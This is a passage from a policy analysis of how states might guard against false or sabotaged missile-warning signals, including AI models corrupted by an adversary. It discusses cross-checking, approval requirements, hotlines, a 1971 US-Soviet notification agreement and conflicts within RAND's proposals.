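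None of the studies tests these measures, but past cases give some evidence. Cross-checking against an independent source has the best record. It showed that the 1979 attack warning was false, and it helps even before anyone knows whether the cause was an accident or sabotage. Requiring approval is less reliable. The operator who shot down Flight 752 needed permission to fire, couldn't reach anyone, and fired without it. A physical lock that prevented firing without approval might have saved the airliner, but in a real attack it could have led to the deaths of the launcher's crew.

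Hotlines are useful when a government has made a mistake and wants to say so quickly. They help much less when a state denies having corrupted another's software, because a guilty state would deny it too. The denial would be more credible if the accused state offered something the other side could check, such as records of its own forces' movements.

An agreement on warning systems would have a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording doesn't mention AI, but it could apply to a corrupted model as easily as to a jammed radar. Other nuclear states could make similar promises, and Ellison and colleagues see a shared interest in leaving space-based warning systems alone. Such a promise would be hard to verify,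 but a state would still have a strong reason to keep it, because corrupting an enemy's warning system could make the enemy launch by mistake.

RAND's proposals also conflict with one another. A review of a serious incident helps allies only if they see the results, but publishing a weakness could damage the credibility RAND wants to protect. Governments will probably share the findings only with a few close partners. An outside observer told that a fatal misreading was an accident would then have no way to check.
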